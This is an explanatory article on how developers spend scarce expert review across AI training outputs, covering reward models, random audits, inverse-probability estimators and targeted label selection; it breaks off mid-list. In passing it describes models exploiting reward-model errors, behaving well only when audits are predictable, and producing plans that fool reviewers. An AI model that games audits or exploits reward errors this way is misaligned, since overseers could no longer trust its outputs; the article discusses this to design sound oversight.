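# Allocating scarce expert oversight across AI training data

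## Why expert judgment is scarce and what it is spent on

Developers train AI systems partly on judgments of the systems' own outputs. On hard tasks, only a few people can judge the outputs well, and a training run produces far more outputs than those people can read. Allocating expert oversight means deciding which outputs the experts see, how many judgments each output gets, and what to use in place of expert judgment for the rest.

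Suppose a developer wants a language model to write better research plans. During training the model writes 100,000 of them, and a specialist needs half an hour to judge one properly. Judging them all would take 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work for one person. To finish within a two-week training run, the developer would need 625 specialists working full time at once.

These figures are close to those from a real experiment. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to write 1,000-word plans for AI alignment experiments. When a trusted judge scored every output, training used on the order of 100,000 scored samples. They treat that result as a ceiling for comparison and call the method impractical for real training. They could run it only because their "expert" was a stronger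 model, Claude Opus 4.5.

Plenty of training needs no expert. If a math problem has a known answer or a program has to pass a set of tests, software can grade the output almost for free. Experts matter where no such check exists, and models are still uneven judges of that work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assessed public models for METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a developer can't yet leave the judging of research plans entirely to another model.

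### How a model learns from judgments

A *label* is a recorded judgment of one or more outputs. An *expert label* comes from a person qualified to judge the output, and developers trust it more than any other signal. A *cheap signal*, such as a crowd worker's vote, a model's score or an automatic test, costs much less but is less reliable. A label can be a rating (this plan deserves 7 out of 10) or a preference comparison (plan A is better than plan B). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that developers usually train on comparisons and keep ratings as extra information.

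Comparisons cover only the plans that somebody compared. To score the others, developers train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts human judgments. It assigns each output a number r. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual way of connecting those numbers to people's choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

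If plan A has a score of 2 and plan B a score of 1, the formula predicts that the specialist will prefer A about 73% of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts 50%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

The next step is *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several plans for the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring plans more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This loop is attractive because it doesn't involve the specialist. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) recommends separating the two steps partly because reinforcement learning takes so many attempts that human feedback on each one is usually impractical. The paper also assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it for many tasks, but notes that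 a yes-or-no answer without an explanation can be as hard to check as to produce.

The reward model's score is a *proxy reward*, an automatic score used in place of the expert's judgment. It will be wrong for some outputs, and reinforcement learning tends to exploit those errors. Suppose the specialist's favorite plans included a long section on risks. The reward model may learn to score any long section on risks highly, and after enough training every plan has one, whether or not the experiment has risks worth discussing. *Over-optimization* is the point in training where the proxy reward keeps rising while the expert's judgment of the outputs gets worse. Developers commonly reduce the reward as the model moves further from its starting point. Lambert regards this as a way to contain the problem and doubts that any method based on a learned reward can remove it. Expert labels are therefore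 useful both for building the proxy reward and for detecting when it has stopped working.

### Why developers cannot collect the labels once

In fields such as image classification, a researcher can pay people to label a million photographs once and then train any number of classifiers on them. *Efficient feedback*, an early essay on Arbital by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, explains why labels can't be reused this way for a system that writes its own answers.

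Christiano's example is a question-answering system. It could be trained to imitate good answers written by people, but imitation gives no credit to a good answer that differs from the human one, and it prevents the system from doing better than the people who wrote the answers. It also leaves the system unprepared for the odd situations its own mistakes create, such as a user complaining about an error no human would have made.

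The alternative is to let the system answer and have a person score its answers. This fixes all of these problems but takes a lot of human time. The scores apply only to one system's answers, so a new system needs new scores, and a system in training needs them continually because its answers change. Christiano worried that this demand for human time would push developers toward training methods with less human involvement, which he considered worse for keeping AI systems under control. He proposed training an evaluator alongside the main system to predict people's ratings, focusing human attention on the most informative cases, learning from unlabeled data too, and testing which forms of feedback work best per hour of human time. Much of the later research follows one of these approaches.

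### Oversight as a problem of quantity

Researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight* and have often attributed it to the difficulty of judging the work. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Under that definition, the problem is that the specialist reads the plan and cannot tell whether it is good.

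Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, accepts that such cases exist but thinks the more central ones are those where people could understand any single action an AI system takes if they spent long enough on it, but the system takes too many actions for them to do this for all of them. In his view, oversight research should therefore aim to get better judgments per hour of human time.

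The argument depends on how much review time each action gets. A developer with 1,000 specialist hours for the 100,000 plans has 36 seconds for each. A specialist who could find a flaw in twenty minutes will miss it in a 36-second reading. Shlegeris expects much of the danger from AI to come from early powerful systems that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that such a system could do something dangerous that an entire project's budget would fail to uncover, but very plausible that it could do something too subtle for a reviewer to catch in the time available.

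He concedes that some outputs might be so subtle that reviewing just one would cost more than the whole project. For those outputs, being too expensive to check is the same as being impossible to check, and no allocation of expert hours will help. Nobody has measured how many real outputs are like this. A reader who replied to the essay agreed with the quantitative picture but raised the complication of obfuscated arguments, which are long chains of reasoning containing a mistake that even an honest expert cannot locate. It is not obvious that more hours would help the expert find it.

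Another exchange under the essay was about what a reviewer should understand. Judging a maze-solving program's left turn on its own makes little sense, because what matters is where the program ends up. The reply gave a change to a codebase as a better example. To judge how good the change is and whether it adds a security hole, a reviewer needs to know its purpose, the surrounding code and the tests, and perhaps even the full record of the AI system's work. The reviewer doesn't need to know the best possible solution, but half an hour per output is already optimistic for such a review.

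The idea predates the essay. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, trace it to a 2016 paper in which Amodei and colleagues described an AI agent with only limited access to its true objective.

### Too few labels, or labels that come too late

Shlegeris distinguishes two ways an oversight process can fall short. It can have too little *throughput*, meaning the budget does not buy enough labels of the required quality, or too much *latency*, meaning the labels arrive too late.

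Money helps more with throughput. Twice as many specialists can judge twice as many plans, if the developer can find them. Extra staff also shorten the queue, but not the time a single judgment takes. If the only convincing test of a research plan is to run the experiment for six weeks, the judgment takes six weeks no matter how many specialists the developer hires.

Slow expert review leaves an AI agent idle when it needs approval before a risky step, and it makes reinforcement learning work worse because the labels lag behind the model. In one version of their method, Ye and Benton collected 100 expert judgments every 50 training steps to check the model, because they found over-optimization hard to reverse. This is easy when the expert is a model. If human specialists spent half an hour on each plan, every check would take 50 hours of work, which would hold up the run for more than a week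 with one specialist or five hours with ten.

Commercial labeling is slower still. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers preference data in weekly batches over six weeks, and the developer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. By then, some of the labels are for outputs from a version of the model that the developer has replaced. Lambert still considers data from the same family of models fresh enough to be useful, but a team that cannot use the data for training right away often wastes it.

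### Training, measuring and catching

Developers use expert labels to train a model, to measure how good it is, and to catch a particular bad output before it does damage. The best way to spend a label budget depends on which of these uses they have in mind.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer has a smaller batch of 10,000 research plans and a budget of 100 expert labels. A score that takes little effort to compute sorts most of the plans into those that look good and those that could go either way. In a further 100 plans, an AI agent would run code on live systems, and 5% of those plans would do real damage. The allocations assume that the developer roughly knows the error rates beforehand.

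| Group of plans | Plans | Actually bad | Labels to train | Labels to measure | Labels to catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap score is confident the plan is good | 9,000 | 1% | 0 | 65 | 0 |
| Cheap score could go either way | 900 | 50% | 100 | 33 | 0 |
| Plan touches live systems | 100 | 5% | 0 | 2 | 100 |

For training, the usual advice is to label the uncertain plans, because the reward model has most to learn from them, though Ye and Benton got no better a proxy reward from selected samples than from random ones. To measure the overall share of bad plans, which is 5.45%, the standard rule from survey statistics gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the spread of its results, so most labels go to the large, routine group. That gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for 100 plans drawn at random. To catch dangerous plans, the developer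 should read all 100 plans that touch live systems and can expect to find all five dangerous ones. The allocation used for measuring would find one about once in ten attempts.

Labels collected for one purpose can be badly misleading when used for another. From the training labels in the table, a developer would estimate that half of the plans are bad, about nine times the true share. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) warn in *Active Testing* that choosing the cases where a model is least certain will probably overstate its error, since those cases tend to be harder than average. They correct for this by choosing cases at random with known, unequal probabilities and weighting the results to account for those probabilities. Weighting could not correct the estimate from the training labels above, because the 9,000 confident plans had no chance of being selected.

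A label can sometimes serve two purposes. Ye and Benton added the expert judgments from their over-optimization checks to the pool they later used to update the proxy reward. Measurement can also use up much of a labeling budget. In the research-plan experiment, they used ten expert-judged samples to write a new *rubric*, a list of grading criteria, for the proxy reward, and 960 to measure how well the resulting grader agreed with the expert.

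### The decisions every scheme makes

Whatever the purpose, someone has to decide which outputs get expert labels, how many labels each output gets, who or what judges them, and what form the judgment takes.

The number of labels per output matters because experts are not perfectly consistent. When Ye and Benton had Claude Opus 4.1 grade the same short story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of four to five points out of 100. Averaging four independent grades would halve that, but the three extra grades could have gone to three other stories.

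Who should judge can depend on the size of the budget. In one experiment on simple classification tasks, Mallen and Belrose priced a high-quality label at $1 and a weak one at 10 cents. It was best to buy only weak labels with a budget of up to $64, a mixture with a budget between $64 and about $1,000, and only high-quality labels with a larger budget.

The form of a judgment affects how long the label stays useful. Christiano pointed out that fixed scores need constant adjustment as a system improves, since work that scored 9 last month would score 6 this month, while "A is better than B" can keep its meaning. Specialists can also write out their reasons, and in Ye and Benton's story-writing experiment, a reward model trained on written reasons held up much longer than one trained on scores alone. With 1,000 hours of specialist time, the developer in the opening example could get 2,000 half-hour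 judgments, 500 two-hour reviews with written reasons, or two independent half-hour judgments on each of 1,000 plans. The simplest scheme is to draw 2,000 plans at random and have a specialist judge each one once.

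## Random spot checks

When a developer picks outputs at random for specialists to read, those outputs resemble, on average, the ones that nobody reads. Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop* proposes a scheme for supervising AI systems that relies on this fact. It compares the scheme with three familiar arrangements: a fully autonomous system acts without supervision, a system with a human in the loop does what a person tells it to do, and a system with a human on the loop acts while a person watches and can override it. With a human in the *counterfactual* loop, the system consults a person about a tiny fraction of its decisions, and in every case does what it predicts the person would have told it to do.

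### How the scheme works

An *audit* is a check of an output by an expert or another trusted judge, and the *audit probability* is the chance that a given output gets one. For the research plans, the scheme would go like this:

1. The model writes the plan that it predicts a specialist would rate highest.
2. A random number generator acts as a biased coin. With an audit probability of 1%, it selects one plan in a hundred for review, regardless of what the plan contains.
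3. If the coin selects the plan, a specialist receives it along with the relevant context and judges it, possibly long after someone has started using it.
4. The developer trains the model on that judgment, which improves its predictions of what specialists approve. The cycle continues for as long as the model is in use.

Christiano gives the example of a 0.001% audit probability, at which a specialist would review about one in 100,000 research plans. Such a low rate can only work if the system can already predict human judgments well. Someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict an objection to any plan that involves dropping them, even without having seen a box dropped. A weaker system needs human labels regularly, though many similar systems can share them. The audit probability also can't fall to zero, because reviewers who step in very rarely will forget how to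 do the job. Christiano thinks this constraint is very weak, since one person could oversee thousands of machines by reviewing a few decisions a day.

### What the coin guarantees

In that essay the coin toss comes before the decision, and the system predicts what the reviewer would say if the coin came up heads. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano puts the toss after the decision, which makes the guarantee easier to state. Let x be the case, y the system's decision, and A a variable that equals 1 if a person audits the decision and 0 otherwise. The coin has the same bias for every case, and the system has already settled on y when it lands, so

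$$P(x, y \mid A = 1) = P(x, y \mid A = 0)$$

Audited and unaudited decisions come from the same distribution. If 5% of the unaudited decisions are bad, on average 5% of the audited ones are bad too. A system can behave well on the audited cases and badly on the rest only by chance.

The usual workflow, in which a developer labels a dataset, trains a system and then deploys it, has no such guarantee. Users may bring cases unlike the training data, and a pattern that held in that data by coincidence may not hold elsewhere.

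The guarantee is that enough audits would reveal poor performance, not that the system will perform well, and it holds only under several assumptions.

### What the scheme assumes

The model must not be able to predict which plans will be audited. If the developer audits only weekday plans because specialists don't work weekends, a model with access to the date could learn to write careful plans on weekdays and careless ones at the weekend. Deciding at random whether to audit each plan, after the model has finished it, prevents this. But specialists can accidentally recreate the problem if they return the longest plans unread, because those plans then have an audit probability of zero, whatever probability the developer chose.

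Training also has to continue. A good record on last month's plans is little comfort if users want different experiments this month. Christiano gives a formal target for this in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, k the delay before new data affects the system (counted in decisions), and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss, compared with a system that does what its developers want, to grow no faster than

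$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

up to a constant factor. If ρk and the constant are both 1, the total loss is at most 100 after 10,000 decisions and 1,000 after a million. The average loss per decision therefore falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The delay matters a lot here. If a deployed model writes 10,000 plans a day, and review and retraining take a week, k is 70,000.

Mathematicians can prove a bound of this kind when the training problem is convex, roughly meaning that it has a single valley for the algorithm to descend into. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, whose training isn't convex, but says he would change his mind if experiments pointed the other way. The bound also allows for periods of poor performance. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a later restatement of the scheme, warns that a system built with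 current methods might perform very badly while it is still adjusting to new cases.

Reviewers can also make mistakes. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe. They expect human judges' random mistakes to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones. If a specialist gives the wrong verdict on a random 10% of plans, good plans still earn more approval than bad ones, so training still favors good plans. If specialists share a consistent bias, the model will learn to exploit it, and will learn faster if they audit more plans.

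Random mistakes, however, distort measurement. If 80% of plans are good, a specialist who gets 10% of verdicts wrong will approve 74% of them. The developer can correct for this only if it knows the error rate.

Reading the output can mislead the reviewer. The restated scheme requires people to produce the labels without any influence from the system's answer. Someone can do this for a forecast by recording what happened without seeing the prediction, but a specialist has to read a research plan to judge it. A plan that fools specialists will therefore get a good label even if the plans to be checked are chosen at random.

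Finally, the developer has to be able to tolerate individual errors. The scheme corrects a fault only after it has shown up in audits, which is too late if the first instance is a disaster. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano gives the extreme case of a predictor that only has to match human performance on average, but that beats people at predicting some trivial detail. Each success on that detail offsets one completely wrong prediction elsewhere, so with enough trivial predictions, the predictor can get every important decision wrong and still meet the standard. A good average doesn't rule this out, although Christiano calls the behavior very unnatural and it is hard to see why ordinary training would produce it.

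Buhl and colleagues keep the stakes low by restricting what the agent can do. It works in an offline data center for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back a research paper, after which the developers reset the data center. AI systems debate every action the agent takes, rather than a random sample, and a model that imitates human judges decides the outcome. Even so, Buhl and colleagues say their argument for keeping errors under control during deployment fails where a few errors could cause great harm. A system can still be harmful when each decision has low stakes. Christiano notes that things could deteriorate in a thousand small steps, none of which people understand.

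### Estimating quality from a few audits

Random audits also let a developer estimate the quality of all outputs, even if some are more likely to be audited than others. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects for the unequal chances by dividing each result by its audit probability. If plans that touch live systems have a 50% chance of being audited and the rest have a 1% chance, each audited plan counts as two plans in the first group and 100 in the second.

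Let y be 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one, p the audit probability, and A the outcome of the coin toss, each with a subscript i for the output in question. The estimated share of good outputs among all N is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{A_i \, y_i}{p_i}$$

The average value of A is p, which cancels the p in the denominator and leaves the true share. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is unbiased as long as every output has some chance of an audit.

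The price is noise. A single coin toss has variance p(1 − p), and dividing the toss by p divides the variance by p². That leaves (1 − p)/p for each good output. If the tosses are independent, these add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1 - p_i}{p_i} \, y_i^2$$

The factor (1 − p)/p is 1 at an audit probability of 50%, 9 at 10%, 99 at 1% and 999 at 0.1%. At low probabilities, cutting the audit probability tenfold makes the standard error about three times as large. Similarly, in the convex case, training on a random 1% of decisions instead of all of them makes the bound on total loss about ten times as large.

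Suppose a model has written 10,000 plans, of which 8,000 are good, and the developer audits each independently with probability 1%. The formula gives a standard error of 8.9 percentage points, which is surprisingly large for about 100 labels. Most of the noise comes from the number of audits, which varies with a standard deviation of about ten. If the developer happens to audit 110 plans and 88 of them are good, the estimate is 88%, even though only 80% of the audited plans were good.

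One remedy is to audit exactly 100 plans, drawn at random. Another is the Hájek estimator, which divides the weighted sum by the sum of the weights instead of by N. With equal audit probabilities, that is just the share of audited plans that are good. Either way, the standard error falls to about 4 points:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

*Comparing the Horvitz-Thompson estimator and Hajek estimator* (2025) cites a 1992 textbook by Särndal, Swensson and Wretman for the advice that the Hájek estimator is usually better when the sample size varies. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator did better in the document's simulation of that case, but the simulation used only ten runs, and its instructions recommend 10,000 for an accurate result.

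With a standard error of 4 points, the developer can be fairly confident that between 72% and 88% of the plans are good. Halving the error would take 400 audits. The total number of plans hardly matters, since 100 audits give about the same precision for a million plans as for 10,000. So a developer who only wants to track average quality can lower the audit probability as output grows.

### What a clean audit leaves open

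Suppose instead that the specialists judge 100 plans and find nothing wrong. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of 100 clean audits is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when q is about 3%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. As many as 300 of the 10,000 plans could still be bad. After n clean audits, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for samples of more than 30. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom were reporting that their operations had no complications.

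The rule ignores anything the developer knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including that knowledge, partly because supposedly neutral starting assumptions can give different answers. After 100 clean audits, one standard neutral assumption gives an expected failure rate of about 1%, and another gives 0.5%. A developer who had found one failure in 1,000 audits of a very similar model, and was willing to count those audits fully, would estimate a rate closer to 0.1%. Whether a new model is similar enough is a judgment call. The paper also warns that cautious upper limits can distort later calculations. If one model has passed 100 audits and another 1,000, comparing their upper limits makes the first look ten times worse only because it was audited less.

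For 10,000 plans, 80% of them good, and half an hour per audit, the figures are:

| Audit probability | Expected audits | Specialist hours | Standard error, plain weighting | Standard error, Hájek | Failure rate still possible if every audit is clean | Chance of auditing one particular bad plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 2.7 points | 1.2 points | 0.3% | 10% |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 8.9 points | 4 points | 3% | 1% |
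| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 28 points | 13 points | 26% | 0.1% |

Random checks are poor at catching rare failures, as the last column shows. If exactly one of the 10,000 plans would destroy a database, auditing 1% of them will miss it 99 times out of 100. Even with 69 such plans, the developer would have only an even chance of seeing one, so finding rare failures requires other methods.

### Time for long reviews

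With 50 hours of specialist time, auditing 1% of the 10,000 plans allows half an hour per review, compared with 18 seconds if every plan were reviewed. The system doesn't have to wait for the verdict, because it acts on its prediction of what the reviewer would say. Christiano points out that a reviewer could spend hours on a decision that the machine made in seconds, and that the reviewer could even be a large group of people. The system would then learn to predict careful judgments instead of hurried ones. To test whether it has succeeded, he suggests recording the circumstances of a decision, letting people deliberate on it at length, and seeing whether the AI system or a person deciding on the spot better predicts their conclusion.

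The best review length depends on the budget, because longer reviews leave time for fewer audits. Suppose specialists miss a third of the bad plans in half an hour but catch all of them in two hours. If 80% of plans are good, specialists will approve about 87% in half-hour reviews, and more audits won't remove that overestimate. With 50 hours of specialist time, the developer can get 100 short reviews or 25 long ones, and the typical total error is similar, at about 7.5 and 8 percentage points. With 200 hours, it is about 7 points for short reviews and 4 for long ones. Long reviews also delay retraining, which increases k.

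### When full randomization is unnecessary

Christiano considers the whole scheme "overkill" in most cases, and he would be surprised if researchers ever really needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose their training cases. It is usually enough to keep the training data close to the inputs the system receives in use, and to collect more data after deployment. He values the scheme because it still works in extreme cases with fairly little overhead, which suggests that scarce labels and changing conditions need not rule out training powerful systems on human judgments.

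The cost of fresh labels remains a problem. Christiano calls it an especially important challenge for this scheme in his Arbital essay on feedback, where he favored targeted selection. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tests random audits against targeted ones. In the random audits, an independent coin toss determines whether each output that a cheap checker has accepted is audited.

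## Choosing which outputs the expert sees

Random selection uses many expert labels on outputs that the developer would have treated the same way without them. If a signal that takes no expert time gives a research plan a 99% chance of being good, and such estimates are usually right, half an hour of a specialist's time on that plan will rarely change anything. Targeted selection tries to use that half hour on an output where the specialist's label could change a decision. To do this, the developer needs to estimate how useful each label would be.

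### The value of a label

A label's value is the expected gain from the better decision it allows, minus its cost. Suppose that accepting a good plan pays 1, accepting a bad one costs 2, and rejecting a plan pays nothing. If p is the probability that the plan is good, accepting it pays p − 2(1 − p) on average, or 3p − 2. Without a label, the developer should therefore accept the plan only if p is above two thirds. With a perfect label, the developer accepts the plan only when it is good, which pays p on average. Before subtracting its cost, the label is worth the difference:

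$$V(p) = p - \max(0,\ 3p - 2)$$

When p is 0.6, accepting the plan would lose 0.2 on average, so the developer rejects it and gets nothing. A perfect label raises the expected payoff from 0 to 0.60. When p is 0.95, accepting the plan already has an expected payoff of 0.85, and a perfect label adds only 0.10. If half an hour of specialist time costs the equivalent of 0.2, only the first label is worth buying.

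Real specialists make mistakes, so the last column of the table gives the value of a label from someone who is right 90% of the time.

| Probability that the plan is good | Best choice without a label | Value of a perfect label | Value of a 90% accurate label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Reject | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | Reject | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.60 | Reject | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.67 | Either | 0.67 | 0.53 |
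| 0.80 | Accept | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | Accept | 0.10 | 0 |

The label in the bottom row is worth zero because the developer would accept the plan whatever the specialist said. If the specialist calls the plan bad, the probability that it is good falls from 95% to 68%, which is still above the two-thirds threshold. Two "bad" verdicts from specialists who err independently would lower the probability to 19%, and the developer would then reject the plan. The option of two labels is therefore worth about 0.07, but a developer who values labels one at a time would never buy either, because the first alone is worth nothing.

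So far the label has affected only the plan that the specialist read. In training, it also changes the reward model, which changes the scores of thousands of other plans. To calculate the label's value exactly, the developer would have to retrain the reward model for every possible answer to every candidate question. Nobody does this for large models, so researchers use measures that are easier to compute.

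### Scores that stand in for the value

The most common score is the model's uncertainty. For a yes-or-no label, the usual measure is entropy:

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

Entropy peaks at 1 bit when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when the model is certain. It doesn't account for the payoffs. Plans with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same entropy, 0.72 bits, but a perfect label is worth twice as much for the plan at 0.8. Entropy also doesn't distinguish a model's ignorance from real disagreement among specialists. If specialists split evenly over a plan, one more verdict is close to a coin toss, and the model learns little from it.

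Ensembles help with this. The developer trains several reward models on different random samples of the labels and picks the outputs on which their predictions differ most. If all the models have learned that specialists split evenly over a plan, they all predict 50% and the plan gets a low disagreement score. But reward models that start from the same language model and learn from overlapping data tend to make the same mistakes. If they all overrate long sections on risks, their predictions won't differ on those sections, and no specialist will see them.

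*Expected information gain* is the amount by which a label should reduce uncertainty about the reward model itself. With M models in an ensemble, the developer can estimate it as the entropy of their average prediction minus the average of their separate entropies:

$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

If ten models all predict 50%, both terms are 1 bit and the expected gain is zero. If five predict 90% and five predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but each model's entropy is 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. This score gives all information equal weight, however useful it is. A label that teaches the model how specialists rate plans in a field no user asks about can score as highly as one that improves most of the model's decisions.

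Scoring outputs one by one causes another problem when specialists label in batches. The 100 highest-scoring plans may be near copies of each other, in which case the model would learn little more from the rest after the first few labels. Diversity methods vary the batch, for example by repeatedly adding the plan least similar to those already in it. However, they ignore what a label would change, and they tend to select oddities such as garbled plans, because these differ most from the others.

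### Choosing again after every label

Each label changes the estimates, and therefore the best choice of what to label next. Researchers study such problems as *multi-armed bandits*, a name that comes from slot machines. A player facing several machines with unknown payouts has to weigh the expected winnings from the next play against what they would learn about the payouts.

Chen, Lin and Zhou treated a crowdsourcing budget this way. Each item has an unknown chance that a random worker would call it good, and the goal is to correctly classify as many items as possible as above or below 50%. If every value of that chance is equally likely at first, the developer has a 50% probability of classifying an item correctly, and one vote raises this to 75%. Under the *knowledge-gradient* policy, the next vote goes to the item where it is expected to raise this probability the most.

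This policy gets stuck because a second vote on an item appears to have no value. After one "good" vote, the next is "good" with probability two thirds, which raises the probability of a correct classification to 87.5%, and "bad" with probability one third, which lowers it to 50%. The average is 75%, the same as before the second vote. Chen, Lin and Zhou solved this with an optimistic version that ranks items by the better of the two possible results. An unlabeled item then scores 25 percentage points, an item with one vote each way about 19, and an item with a single vote 12.5. The optimistic policy therefore labels every item once and later favors items with split votes.

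The same problem arises when an AI system has to pay to see its own reward. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that chooses an action in each round and always receives the reward, but finds out how large it was only if it pays a fee c. Over n rounds, the agent tries to minimize its *regret*, the amount it loses compared with taking the best action every time and never paying:

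$$\text{Regret}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} (\mu^* - R_t + c\,Q_t)\right]$$

Here μ* is the best action's average reward, R_t is the reward in round t, and Q_t is 1 if the agent pays and 0 otherwise. In the worst case, regret grows in proportion to n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) in an ordinary bandit problem. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 against 1,000, ignoring constants. The difference comes from actions with nearly equal average rewards. In an ordinary bandit problem, the agent loses little reward by trying the slightly worse action while learning which is better. Here each observation also costs c, however small the difference between the actions. A developer who asks specialists to rank two almost equally good plans has the same problem.

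Krueger and colleagues show that the best strategy is to pay to see rewards for a while and then stop for good, because an agent that skips a payment knows no more in the next round and has less time left to use what it might learn. A greedy agent stops too early, since a single reward rarely changes which action looks best. Their rule estimates how many rewards in a row the agent would have to see before it favored a different action. The agent pays only if the total fee for seeing them is less than a set multiple of what it expects to lose by committing to its current favorite. For example, if the fee is 2, the estimate is 20 rewards and the multiple is 1, the agent keeps paying as long as the expected loss is above 40. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, this rule came close to the best alternative but never beat it, though its performance suffered less when the fee changed.

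Stopping for good makes sense only because rewards in this problem follow fixed distributions. The outputs of a model in training keep changing, so its developer can't stop buying labels for long. Another of their observations does apply to model training. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing that position's value can't help an agent choose a move, and the agent shouldn't request it. Similarly, if every research plan contains the same compulsory paragraph, there is no point in having experts rate it.

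### Choosing comparisons

When the labels are comparisons, the developer has a *dueling bandit* problem, in which it chooses two answers and learns only which one the expert prefers. Algorithms for this problem are usually designed to find the best answer without wasting many comparisons on poor ones. *Optimal design*, an older branch of statistics, instead selects the comparisons that determine the reward model most precisely. A D-optimal design minimizes the volume of the region that plausibly contains the model's parameters, and a G-optimal design minimizes the uncertainty of the model's least certain prediction.

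Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that both criteria depend on how wide a confidence interval is and ignore where it lies. Suppose the reward difference between plans A and B is between 1 and 5. The interval is wide, but A is clearly better. If the difference between plans C and D is between −0.3 and 0.5, the interval is narrow, but either plan could be better. Zhao and Jun's simpler method scores each pair by half the interval's width minus the size of the estimated difference. The pair A and B scores −1 and the pair C and D scores 0.3, so C and D get the next label.

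They prove that this can save many labels. In their example, no pair provides information about any other, and every pair has a reward difference of 1 except one, which has a small difference ε. For d pairs, a G-optimal method needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while their method needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε equal to 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features, though they also report savings on real preference data.

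Their goal is to order every pair correctly, so misordering a near-tie counts as much as preferring a terrible plan to an excellent one. By the reasoning of the accept-or-reject example, misordering a near-tie should count for very little. Half of the 200 labels in the example go to a pair whose order hardly matters. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes the key challenge as finding the large uncertainties most relevant to improving the model. That criterion is closer to the value of a label.

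### Tests against random choice

Early results for targeted selection in reinforcement learning were mixed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. They sent people the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. To test this method, they repeated the training with random pairs, using 700 simulated labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. On some tasks, selecting by disagreement led to worse performance than selecting at random. They called their disagreement measure a crude approximation and said that ideally they would select pairs by the expected value of the information.

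Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, came closer to that. They trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters on about 17,400 math problems, with a labeling budget that covered the correct answers to 20% of them. Each model wrote eight solutions to every problem. If a problem had no label, the most common of the eight answers counted as correct. When models train on these majority answers alone, performance eventually collapses, because wrong majority answers earn rewards and become more common.

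Reinforcement learning of this kind compares each solution's reward with the average for its group of eight and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the solution's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. Wang and colleagues measure how misleading a majority answer is by the distance between the advantages it produces, Ã, and those that the correct answer would produce, A:

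$$s = \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert_2$$

In one of their examples, the answer 3 won the vote with two of the eight solutions, while only one solution gave the correct answer, 6. Under the vote, the two solutions with 3 have an advantage of 1.73 each and the others −0.58. Under the correct answer, the solution with 6 has an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38. The gap between the two lists is 4.41. The gap is zero when the majority is right. Its maximum, 5.66, occurs when, for example, seven solutions agree on a wrong answer and the eighth is correct. Selection by uncertainty would skip this most harmful case, because the solutions mostly agree and entropy would be low.

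The gap can't guide purchases directly, because calculating it requires the correct answer. Wang and colleagues' practical method, CARE, predicts it:

1. A small classifier estimates the chance that each majority answer is correct, using the answers, their lengths and the model's internal activations.
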